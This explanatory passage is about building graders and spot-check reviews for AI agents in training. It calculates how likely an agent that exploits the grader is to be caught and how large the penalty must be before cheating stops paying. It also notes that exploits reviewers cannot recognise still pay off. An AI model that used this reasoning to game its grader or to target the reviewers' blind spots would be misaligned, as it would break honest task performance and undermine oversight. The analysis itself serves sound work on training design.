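The grader also has to know the right answer for any date it might pick. For date formats, developers can write a reference program or check a general property, such as whether converting a date and converting it back returns the original. For a vague request to make a customer's software easier to use, they can't generate fresh cases with known answers, and will probably need a human or a model as the judge. They can still have people examine a random sample of attempts in depth. If people examine 5% of attempts and recognise every exploit they see, an agent that exploits the grader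 on 60 tasks has a 95% chance of getting caught at least once. But each exploit still has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, so cheating lowers the agent's expected reward only if the penalty for getting caught is more than 19 times the reward for getting away with it. The penalty also trains the agent on the reviewers' judgment, so the agent would still gain from any exploit they couldn't recognise.
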